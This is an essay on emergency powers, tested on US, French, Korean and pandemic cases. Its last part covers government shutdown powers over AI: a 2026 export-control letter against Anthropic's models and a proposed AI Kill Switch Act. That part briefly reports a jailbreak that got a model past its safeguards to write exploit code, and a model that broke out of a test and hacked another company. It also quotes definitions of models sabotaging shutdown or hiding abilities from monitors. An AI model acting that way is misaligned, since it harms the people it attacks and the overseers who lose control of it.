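The United States is easier to check because presidents publish their renewals. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) count the emergencies declared under a 1977 statute that lets the president restrict foreign transactions and block property. They made this official count for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The version updated to 1 September 2025 lists 77 such emergencies, with 46 still in force, up from 39 in January 2024. The full total was higher because some emergencies rest on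 other statutes. The same service had found 30 emergencies of all kinds in February 2019 (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*) and 40 in April 2022 (Casey and Wilhelm 2022).

The oldest emergency under the National Emergencies Act dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records a renewal in November 2025, when the emergency was almost forty-six years old. Another Iranian emergency, from April 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. A third, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had by then been renewed every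 year for twenty-five years (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

Emergencies do last, but many of them freeze the assets of foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, which is very different from indefinite detention. They also end more often than the totals suggest. Of the first 33 on the Brennan Center's list, all declared by September 2001, presidents have ended 23 or let them expire, though they replaced several with newer versions. The emergency over apartheid South Africa, for example, lasted from 1985 to 1991.

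The evidence that emergencies spread is more worrying. *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president* (Lonsdorf, 2025) describes how Trump used emergency declarations to support fossil fuel production, the border wall and sweeping tariffs, all ordinary subjects of party politics. In August 2026 he declared another emergency to protect the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) recalls Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

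The tariffs also show that a court can reverse some of this. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the 1977 statute does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. The president signed an order ending certain tariff actions the same day. Importers had been paying for months by then, but the ruling's effect would be hard to explain if the emergency had put the president beyond the law.

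France is a better test of whether emergency measures pass into ordinary law. After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency (*état d'urgence*). Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how it was meant to last twelve days but continued until 2017. Officials could order house searches and confine people to their homes without a judge's approval. Within weeks they used this power to confine two dozen climate activists before an international conference in Paris, although the activists had nothing to do with the attacks.

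Just before the emergency expired in 2017, parliament wrote several emergency powers into permanent law, including the powers to restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. Johnson concludes that the emergency ended only in form, and notes that the measures disproportionately affected Muslims.

The substance did change somewhat, though. Under the new law, the police needed a judge's permission to search a home, and an official who restricted a suspect's movements had to let him move at least within his own town, so that he could work and see his family. A suspect in 2018 had less protection than in 2014 but more than in 2016. Agamben was right about the direction of the change, but his theory has no way of measuring its extent.

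### Whether Guantánamo was a space without law

Agamben rejected both the view that emergencies fall within the law and the view that they fall outside it. He placed them on a threshold where inside and outside blur, and Guantánamo is his best example. MERIP's *The Guantanamo Black Hole* (2004) similarly places the detainees both inside and outside the rule of law. The American government used legal arguments and official orders to keep them out of reach of the courts.

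Johns (2005) argues the opposite in *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*. She sees the camp as an extreme case of legal classification, in which rules were overtaking the exception. The military order defined who could be detained and required adequate food, shelter and medical care. Tribunals classified the detainees, and review boards considered their release. Johns argues that these procedures helped officials avoid the experience of making an exceptional decision, since an interrogator or guard who follows a manual need not feel that he is deciding anything.

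More law should help if the trouble at Guantánamo was a lack of law, but it may make things worse if officials used rules to spread and disguise responsibility. Johns's account resembles Dyzenhaus's case against grey holes.

Agamben could reply that he never denied that officials write rules for a state of exception, and that he thought they go to great lengths to keep the lawless space connected to the law. But if he can treat a lack of rules as proof that the law has withdrawn, and can also treat an abundance of them as proof that lawyers are hiding the withdrawal, it is hard to think of any evidence that would count against him. Brännström's *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument* makes the related complaint that Agamben's idea of law is too rigid. Legal arguments are often open to dispute, and a detainee's lawyer may win some of them.

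Lawyers did win some cases for Guantánamo detainees, but slowly. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court held that foreign detainees there could ask a federal court to review their detention. Humphreys thinks Agamben should have discussed the courts, but he doesn't regard the case as a clear victory, because Congress took most of that review away in December 2005. Two years after Humphreys wrote, the court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that the detainees had a constitutional right to review that Congress could not remove in this way. Most of the roughly 780 men held there eventually left, many because of government rather than court decisions, and fifteen remained in January 2025.

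American emergency statutes are grounds for an equally direct challenge to the conceptual claim. Casey and colleagues cite Scheppele's view that these statutes bring emergencies inside the constitutional order, because Congress deals with them through ordinary legislation. Scheppele agrees with Agamben that emergency government has become normal, but she concludes that the law now governs emergencies, while he concludes that the exception has displaced the law. Which description is better probably varies from case to case, because it depends on whether anyone can still enforce a given statute's limits, as importers did in 2026.

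### Whether legal reform can help

Agamben did not think that governments could simply return to the rule of law. He warned that when one person holds both the power to suspend law and the power to apply it, and the exception becomes the rule, the system turns into "a killing machine". In his view, reformers who want tighter emergency laws are repairing part of that system. He hoped instead for a politics that would loosen the connection between law and life.

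The philosopher Judith Butler suggested reading the Geneva Conventions more generously and drafting a new international document to give the Guantánamo detainees the status of prisoners of war. MERIP doubted that this would be enough, because the American government claimed that even universal rules have exceptions and could say the same of the new document. That limits what drafting can do, but this is true of any rule that someone powerful wants to break, including the law against murder, and people don't conclude that such rules are useless.

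Agamben's alternative is hard to describe. *Lawless Sovereignty* (2009) accepts much of his analysis but finds that he never explains how to challenge the power he describes. He later wrote about a "destituent" power that would make an existing order inoperative without replacing it, much like Benjamin's pure violence. *Stasis*, an essay on the *Homo Sacer* books, tries to make the idea revolutionary and calls Agamben's own conclusions conservative. Neither version gives legislators guidance on how to vote on emergency bills.

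The more damaging objection is that the theory gives no way to tell better emergency regimes from worse ones. Agamben's history includes Lincoln, Roosevelt, the Nazis and the Italian earthquake. He says that governing through the exception threatens to erase the traditional distinction between forms of constitution, but his critics can reply that his own account erases it by leaving out the features that distinguish them. Humphreys finds the book's treatment of the separation of powers minimal and inconclusive. He cites a study of 147 constitutions, of which 50 let the executive declare an emergency alone, 49 required parliament's confirmation, and 16 left the decision entirely to the legislature.

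Johnson's comparison suggests that such differences matter. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, which its parliament, the Knesset, regularly renews. France ended its emergency but kept some of the powers. Germany's Basic Law has separate rules for four kinds of emergency, each requiring legislative approval. Johnson attributes permanent emergencies to poor design, since drafters take far more care over how an emergency begins than over how it ends. Germany is a weak test of whether better design would help, because it has never relied on those provisions during an attack like the ones that prompted the French emergency. Still, Johnson's explanation gives reformers something specific to fix, whereas on Agamben's view all three countries have the same underlying problem.

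Agamben's defenders can answer that he was not trying to rank constitutions. Humphreys criticises the book but values it for examining what courts and parliaments take for granted when they argue about an emergency. Cercel, in *Law's Disappearance*, wants to recover the theory's power to disrupt lawyers' assumption that every legal situation has a meaning they can interpret. On this defence, the book offers a warning rather than a legal test. A reader who accepts this may still need Rossiter or Ackerman to decide whether a particular emergency should continue.

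### The dispute over the pandemic

On 26 February 2020, when the first Italian towns were already in lockdown, Agamben published an article in the newspaper *il manifesto* about what he called the invention of an epidemic. He relied on a statement by Italy's National Research Council that there was no epidemic in the country and that most infections were mild. He suggested that terrorism was exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures and that a virus offered the ideal pretext for them. By the end of March, Italy had recorded more than 12,000 deaths.

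His friend Jean-Luc Nancy, a French philosopher, replied the next day. Nancy wrote that the new virus was far more dangerous than influenza, which at least had a vaccine, and that governments were struggling to carry out the measures rather than enjoying them. He added that when doctors once told him he needed a heart transplant, Agamben was one of the few people who advised against it. If he had followed that advice, he would probably have died soon afterwards.

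In March Agamben answered that he was asking what people were willing to give up to survive. Italians had accepted that their relatives would die alone and have no funerals, and he concluded that society believed in nothing but bare life. In May he compared professors who agreed to teach only online with those who had sworn loyalty to the Fascist regime in 1931.

In *Homo Sacer*, "bare life" applied to people whom the state could abandon or kill. In 2020 Agamben changed its meaning by applying it to people whom the state was trying, often clumsily, to keep alive, and most of whom wanted it to. A defender can say that both policies treat a person as only a body. That argument has some force for a patient who died without visitors, but it ignores the difference between being kept alive and being abandoned or killed, which mattered most to everyone else in the ward.

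Some defenders separate the theory from its author. Adam Kotsko, who has translated many of Agamben's books, criticised the pandemic articles in 2022 but did not abandon the earlier work. Antal (2025), in *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics*, uses Agamben to explain how populist governments exploit real crises by managing them permanently instead of solving them. But Antal also reports a survey of about 106 countries by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, which found that, up to July 2020, 52 per cent had responded to the pandemic through legislation. Democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to use the emergency provisions of their constitutions (42 per cent against 33 per cent). Some countries, including China and Cuba, took executive measures without a clear legal basis.

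Events in Italy partly supported Agamben's argument. In March 2020 the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, confined the whole population by a decree that parliament had not voted on, which is close to what Agamben meant by the force of law without law. The government then issued a measure listing the restrictions that such decrees could impose. Parliament approved it, and the Constitutional Court upheld the arrangement in 2021. Ministers had declared the state of emergency for six months, but it lasted twenty-six and ended on 31 March 2022. Two months later Hungary's government, which had also been ruling by decree because of the pandemic, cited the war in Ukraine as its new reason for doing so.

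## Whether law or politics restrains a government in a crisis

Agamben thought emergency government was no longer bound by law, and this appalled him. Posner and Vermeule agree that law does little to restrain a government in a crisis, but they are much less alarmed because they think politics restrains it instead.

*Terror in the Balance* (2007) argues that judges and legislators should defer to the executive during an emergency. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) goes further, arguing that legal limits no longer do much to constrain American presidents, even in ordinary times.

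### Why they expect legal limits to give way

The earlier book starts from a trade-off between security and liberty. A competent government has already taken every measure that adds security without reducing liberty, so it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. When the danger rises, the best balance moves towards security. A judge who strikes down a measure must therefore think that the government has misjudged the danger, or that the measure achieves nothing.

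Posner and Vermeule doubt that judges can assess emergency measures well. The executive has the intelligence reports and can act within hours, while a court hears one case at a time, often months later, on evidence that the government supplies. As *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises the argument, even when the executive goes wrong, there is little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters. They may be just as frightened as the executive, a point Vermeule also made against Ackerman.

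Legislators also do not want to be blamed for refusing a government's request in a crisis. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress voted to let the president use force against those responsible, with one member dissenting. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, in a three-page draft that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress passed a longer version within two weeks.

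They think older statutes constrain the government no better. A Law & Liberty review of the second book reports that they treat the War Powers Act of 1973, which was meant to limit undeclared wars, as a dead letter. The general statute on how agencies make rules has lasted, but only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it needs to. Their theory borrows heavily from Schmitt, but its president must still face election.

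The president declares the emergency, holds the emergency power and mostly decides how far it extends, usually under an existing statute. The power ends when it becomes too unpopular to keep, and voters judge afterwards how it was used.

### Credibility and the fear of tyranny

A president with this much freedom has trouble winning trust. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, point out that a president with bad motives can give the same speeches as a public-spirited one, and people without access to secret information cannot tell them apart. Voters and legislators may then refuse an honest president powers he needs. He therefore has reason to limit his own power in ways a dishonest president would find harder to accept, for example by giving important posts to the other party. Franklin Roosevelt did this in 1940, when he put Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments.

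The argument is ingenious because it derives restraint from self-interest. But it applies best to a president who needs something from people who doubt him. A president who can act under existing statutes, and whose supporters are satisfied, has much less reason to reassure doubters.

In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), Posner and Vermeule call the American fear of dictatorship irrational. The United States has never had a dictator or come close to having one. They find it implausible that the fear prevented dictatorship, and think there is better evidence for other explanations. The most obvious is wealth. In data that the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues published in 2000, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Posner and Vermeule also argue that the fear has blocked useful reforms.

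The American record cannot settle this, because Americans have feared tyranny throughout their history, which leaves no period without that fear for comparison. The argument also counts only outright dictatorship. In reply to two political scientists who had likewise found that wealth protects democracies from collapse, *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022) argues that they did not distinguish sharply enough between collapse and backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions. Backsliding is a particular problem for Posner and Vermeule's theory. If elections are the main restraint on a president, a government that makes elections harder for it to lose is removing that restraint, even if nobody would call the country a dictatorship yet.

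### Whether the executive knows more

The executive usually knows more than a court, but it may not use what it knows or share it. General John DeWitt, who ordered Japanese Americans off the West Coast, justified the order partly by reports of signals to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated those reports and found nothing to support them. Justice Department lawyers knew this before the Supreme Court heard *Korematsu*, but the government did not plainly tell the judges in its brief. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction four decades later because of this omission.

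Posner and Vermeule can reply that errors and even lies by the executive do not show that judges would have done better. That reply is fair for the first days of a crisis, but it gets weaker every month. A court can learn the facts over time if someone makes the government produce them, and a rule of deference removes the pressure on the government to do so.

### Whether politics can do without law

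Healy, of the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks Posner and Vermeule's description of the modern presidency is quite strong, but that they wrongly infer what presidents should do from what they do. The description itself also has a problem, because political restraint seems to depend on legal facts.

In March 2004, the Justice Department concluded that part of President Bush's secret surveillance programme was unlawful and refused to approve its renewal. Voters did not yet know about the programme, but senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. He was presumably worried about a political scandal, but there would have been no scandal without a legal conclusion for the officials to resign over.

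The response to the 2008 financial crisis had the same mixture. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) opens with a White House meeting on 25 September 2008, held as officials tried to rescue the banks. The Treasury was negotiating with Congress because it had no legal authority to spend $700 billion on its own. Four days later the House rejected the plan by 228 to 205, and members got more money for their own priorities before they passed it. Posner and Vermeule are right that Congress gave way, but it could bargain only because the law required its consent.

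Elections are themselves legal arrangements, with dates and terms that a president cannot choose. They are also infrequent, and a president in a second term does not face another one. Ferejohn wonders whether a four-year term and a weak impeachment procedure make electoral control of a president an illusion. He suggests that anyone who wants strong executive government should look at parliamentary systems, where the executive needs continuing support.

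Elections protect people least when the majority fears them, as polls about Japanese Americans showed in 1942, and foreigners held on suspicion of terrorism cannot vote. A government's need for credibility may make their treatment worse, since being harsh to them can win the majority's trust. Posner and Vermeule's best answer is that courts have often failed the same people. But the Belmarsh detainees won their case even though they could not vote and had little public sympathy.

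### Rules for people in a hurry

The legal theorist Stephen Holmes challenged the underlying assumption that rules slow a government down. In *In Case of Emergency*, Holmes (2009) describes two nurses rushing in to prepare a transfusion for his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall. One held the bag of blood and the other held the girl's medical file. Each read the details aloud, and then they swapped and did it again. They followed this routine even though they had no time to spare, because people under pressure make mistakes and the wrong blood can kill.

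Lifeboats similarly depend on preparation before an emergency. The *Titanic* carried boats for 1,178 people, far too few for everyone aboard, yet only about 700 survived, partly because the crew lowered many boats with empty seats. Neither passengers nor crew had drilled properly. Ships now hold regular drills so that people learn in advance where to go.

Elaine Scarry argues more broadly in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people should keep following procedures in a crisis, including constitutional rules on going to war. She says in The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011) that governments use the claim of emergency to persuade people that there is no time for deliberation, whereas she finds thinking and emergency action "deeply compatible". One of her examples, described in Amnesty International USA's *Thinking in an Emergency*, is a midwife in Zambia giving CPR to a newborn. Rescuers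 can give CPR quickly because someone thought the procedure through beforehand and they have practised it.

According to a review in The Christian Century, Scarry sees even nuclear war as a collection of habits, kept up by trained crews on fourteen American submarines. A presidential launch order is fast because thousands of people have drilled for it. Even the fastest emergency power therefore already depends on rules, and the dispute is over who wrote them and whom they bind.

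A defender of deference can accept most of Holmes's hospital comparison. Hospitals write their own protocols, and no judge supervises the treatment, though the family can sue if nurses skip the protocol and the patient dies. Protocols also suit recurring emergencies, like blood loss, much better than a new kind of attack, and Holmes concedes that rules can get in the way when people follow them slavishly. The comparison does show that lack of time is a poor excuse for having no rule, particularly about something as foreseeable as how to treat prisoners, but it doesn't show that courts should second-guess a president in the first hour of a crisis.

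Holmes also denies that the main trade-off is between security and liberty. Resources spent on one threat cannot be spent on another, so a measure can reduce liberty and also leave people less safe. In a newspaper column, *Rules for Calamity and Crisis*, Holmes argues that ignoring rules after 2001 made terrorism worse, because people who think they may be attacked whatever they do have more reason to fight.

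### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution lets martial law alter the powers of the executive and the courts, but does not mention those of the legislature. It requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members (151 of 300) demand it.

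Police blocked the gates, so some members climbed the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. Yoon agreed to end it at about 4.30.

The soldiers could probably have stopped the vote. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not do so. Another commander testified that he had told reinforcements to wait outside the area. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, by eight votes to none. It credited the members' quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

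The criminal courts took longer. On 19 February 2026, 443 days after Yoon declared martial law, a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. It found that he had used troops and police in an illegal attempt to seize the Assembly and arrest politicians, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation to hide this, and using his guards to resist arrest, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026).

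A third case concerned drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang in October 2024. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), the charge was that he wanted to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law. An appeal court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026.

Parts of the South Korean case fit Posner and Vermeule's account well. The text of the constitution did not stop Yoon from sending troops into the Assembly. He failed because he was unpopular, his opponents had won the last legislative election, part of his party deserted him and the army was reluctant. The survival of democracy in a country as rich as South Korea also fits their account.

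The legislature acted within three hours, which counts against the claim that legislatures are too slow. It could act that quickly because the rule already existed and needed no interpretation. Members knew how many votes they needed, and everyone watching knew what the result required. A protest by 190 politicians, with no legal force, would have given a hesitant officer much less to rely on. Yoon could serve only one term, so the next presidential election was no threat to him.

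Even Yoon wanted his declaration of martial law to appear legal. The appeal court that acquitted him of perjury in September 2026 found that he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring it, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). He would have had no reason to falsify a document if he had thought legal forms did not matter.

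The drone case complicates the argument about information. If the courts are right, Yoon knew more than anyone about the danger from the North because he was helping to create it. The crowds outside the Assembly are also a problem for the argument about tyrannophobia. Many older Koreans remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in the city of Gwangju, and it seems unlikely that so many people would have gone out on a winter night without a fear of dictatorship.

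### The tariffs and what replaced them

The American tariff litigation was slower, and its result is more mixed. President Trump announced the first tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act on 1 February 2025 and extended them to most of the world in April. He changed the rates at his discretion. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he raised one duty on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent within a week, and to 125 per cent the next day.

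Five small businesses and twelve states won in the trade court in May 2025 and again on appeal in August. The lower courts suspended their rulings, so importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case on 20 February 2026. It held by six to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. That settled the case, so the majority did not need to decide whether trade deficits were an emergency or whether, as the government maintained, no court could review that question.

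The government turned at once to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary surcharge when the country has a serious balance-of-payments deficit. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government's lawyers had earlier told the appeal court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. The new 10 per cent tariff began on 24 February. In May the trade court ruled that it too was unlawful, but gave relief only to the parties in the case, and the government appealed.

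Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, and these lapsed on 24 July. By then the administration had replacements ready. *Liberation Day 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) describes new duties on more than fifty countries that the administration accused of doing too little about forced labour.

A follower of Posner and Vermeule would say that the president lost in court but kept his policy. He collected a year of tariff revenue before the final ruling, then found another statute within days and a third within months. The main obstacle to extending the 10 per cent tariff was political, because members of Congress faced an election in November and voters were angry about prices.

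That argument leaves out the tariff refunds. No election has ever made a government return a tax to the particular people who paid it. The government owed importers $166 billion and had repaid $100 billion by early August, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026). In June, refunds exceeded customs receipts by $25.6 billion.

The replacement tariffs also rest on a different kind of power. Section 301 of the 1974 Act requires officials to take comments and hold hearings before they impose or change a tariff. ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026) points out that the president can no longer move rates up and down on a whim. Section 301 does not cap the rates, so the law now restrains how he sets tariffs much more than how high he sets them.

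The case also does not test the theory where it is strongest. Trade deficits had lasted for decades, nobody needed secret intelligence to understand them, and a court could take its time without risking lives. Still, the government did obey the ruling. Posner and Vermeule can attribute this to the political damage a president would suffer by defying the Supreme Court. But defiance is damaging because many voters think a president should obey courts, so the distinction between legal and political restraint explains little here.

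On 2 December 2026 two companies sued to recover the 10 per cent tariff for every importer who had paid it, a total of more than $31 billion. James (2026) explains in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* that any refund would go to the importers. Shoppers who paid higher prices have no claim in the case, so their remaining remedy is to vote, as Posner and Vermeule recommend.

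## Government power to shut down AI systems, tested against the models

As with the tariffs, the Trump administration put an existing trade law to a new use in June 2026. It used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, against two of the world's most capable AI models, and within hours nobody anywhere could use them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

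### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending their systems.

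At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

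On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

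### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it had refused. In his view, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, so the letter was a reluctant last resort.

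Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

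Anthropic has the better evidence about what the Amazon researchers had found, because it named the models it had compared, while the government published no technical case. But Lutnick also had to judge whether someone who had found one way past the safeguards would soon find a worse one. Anthropic itself had said that people would probably eventually discover a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that this is true of every company's models, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would have to stop nearly all new releases.

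### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence, where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

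The main doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the department has treated as a service outside the export rules. Three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014 support that reading. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

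The letter was also poorly matched to the danger. The provision on military intelligence applies to named countries, but the letter covered a Canadian programmer as much as a Russian spy. It did not cover Americans, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The judges in the Belmarsh case objected to a similar difference in treatment between foreigners and citizens.

The government's best argument is that some of a model's answers are exports even if access to the model is not. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But, as Harvard Law Review points out, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any answers of that kind.

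A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Posner and Vermeule would probably attribute the withdrawal more to politics than to law. Rozenshtein had predicted that the government would want a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had taken the opposite approach in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its opening section, he refused to stifle the industry with burdensome regulation. The order invited companies to show the government their most advanced models for up to thirty days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order also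 expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

The letter did not strictly contradict the order, because Lutnick relied on an older statute. But a company that read the order on 2 June would have concluded it could release a model without a licence. Under Gross's model, Lutnick would have admitted that the law gave him no clear power and asked Congress to approve what he had done. Instead, he stretched the export rules, and a later secretary can now cite his reading of them.

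### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, on 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and it would create an explicit emergency power.

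1. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, finds that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement.
2. The secretary may then order the company to take action proportionate to the incident. This can mean suspending one user's account or shutting down the whole system.
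3. The company must comply as soon as practicable, warn users where it can, and preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Officials then check that it has complied. Disobeying the order can cost up to $20 million a day.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary has not answered after five days, the law treats the silence as a refusal.
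5. The company has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.
6. The secretary reports to Congress on the finding, the action ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for the report.

The bill sets no end date for the order, requires no vote in Congress to continue it, and does not oblige the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. A company could then argue that the order is no longer proportionate, but it might have nowhere to make the argument. If an order is justified in its first week but pointless by the fourth month, both the 48-hour and the 60-day periods will already have run out.

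Treating silence as refusal at least gives the company a definite answer within a week. But it lets the secretary refuse without giving reasons, and Dyzenhaus thinks officials owe people reasons that a court can examine. The bill also gives only the company the right to go to court, although the June lawsuit came from a customer.

An event counts as a covered incident if a system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down, does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, also counts.

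People outside the government can count deaths and estimate damage. The last two kinds are much looser because they don't require anyone to have been harmed. It is hard to tell whether the Fable 5 jailbreak would have qualified. A model that helps a user against its developer's instructions might count as out of control, and the secretary would decide.

The bill may also not cover incidents like the one that preceded it. It applies to companies that sell access to a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The secretary could extend the law to more companies and systems through annual rules. That would help close the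 gap, but it would also give the secretary a say in the scope of their own power.

The House sent the bill to committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### California and Amodei

California may act sooner. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill containing a kill switch in 2024, revived the idea in September 2026. On 18 November his office published recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. The recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

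These proposals are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The list of proposals in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not specify who would declare the emergency or how long an order could last. It includes independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, which the federal bill does not. If the testers did their work properly, some evidence about a model would exist before anyone had to decide whether to shut it down.

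Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the federal government to have such powers. In an essay published days before the June letter, he argued that it should be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power on the day it shut down its models, but complained that the letter had not followed a fair or transparent process.

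In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei went further and proposed that the government be able to block risky training. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, but no general pause.

A power to block training is more like the licensing of nuclear reactors than like emergency rule. It is always in force, so Rossiter's tests about who begins and ends an emergency don't apply. Officials would also have to rely on forecasts, because there would be no finished model to examine. But blocking a model at that stage has the advantage that nobody depends on it yet, whereas Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when the letter arrived.

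### How the letter and the bill score

The table applies Rossiter's eleven tests, by number, and the main parts of Ackerman's plan.
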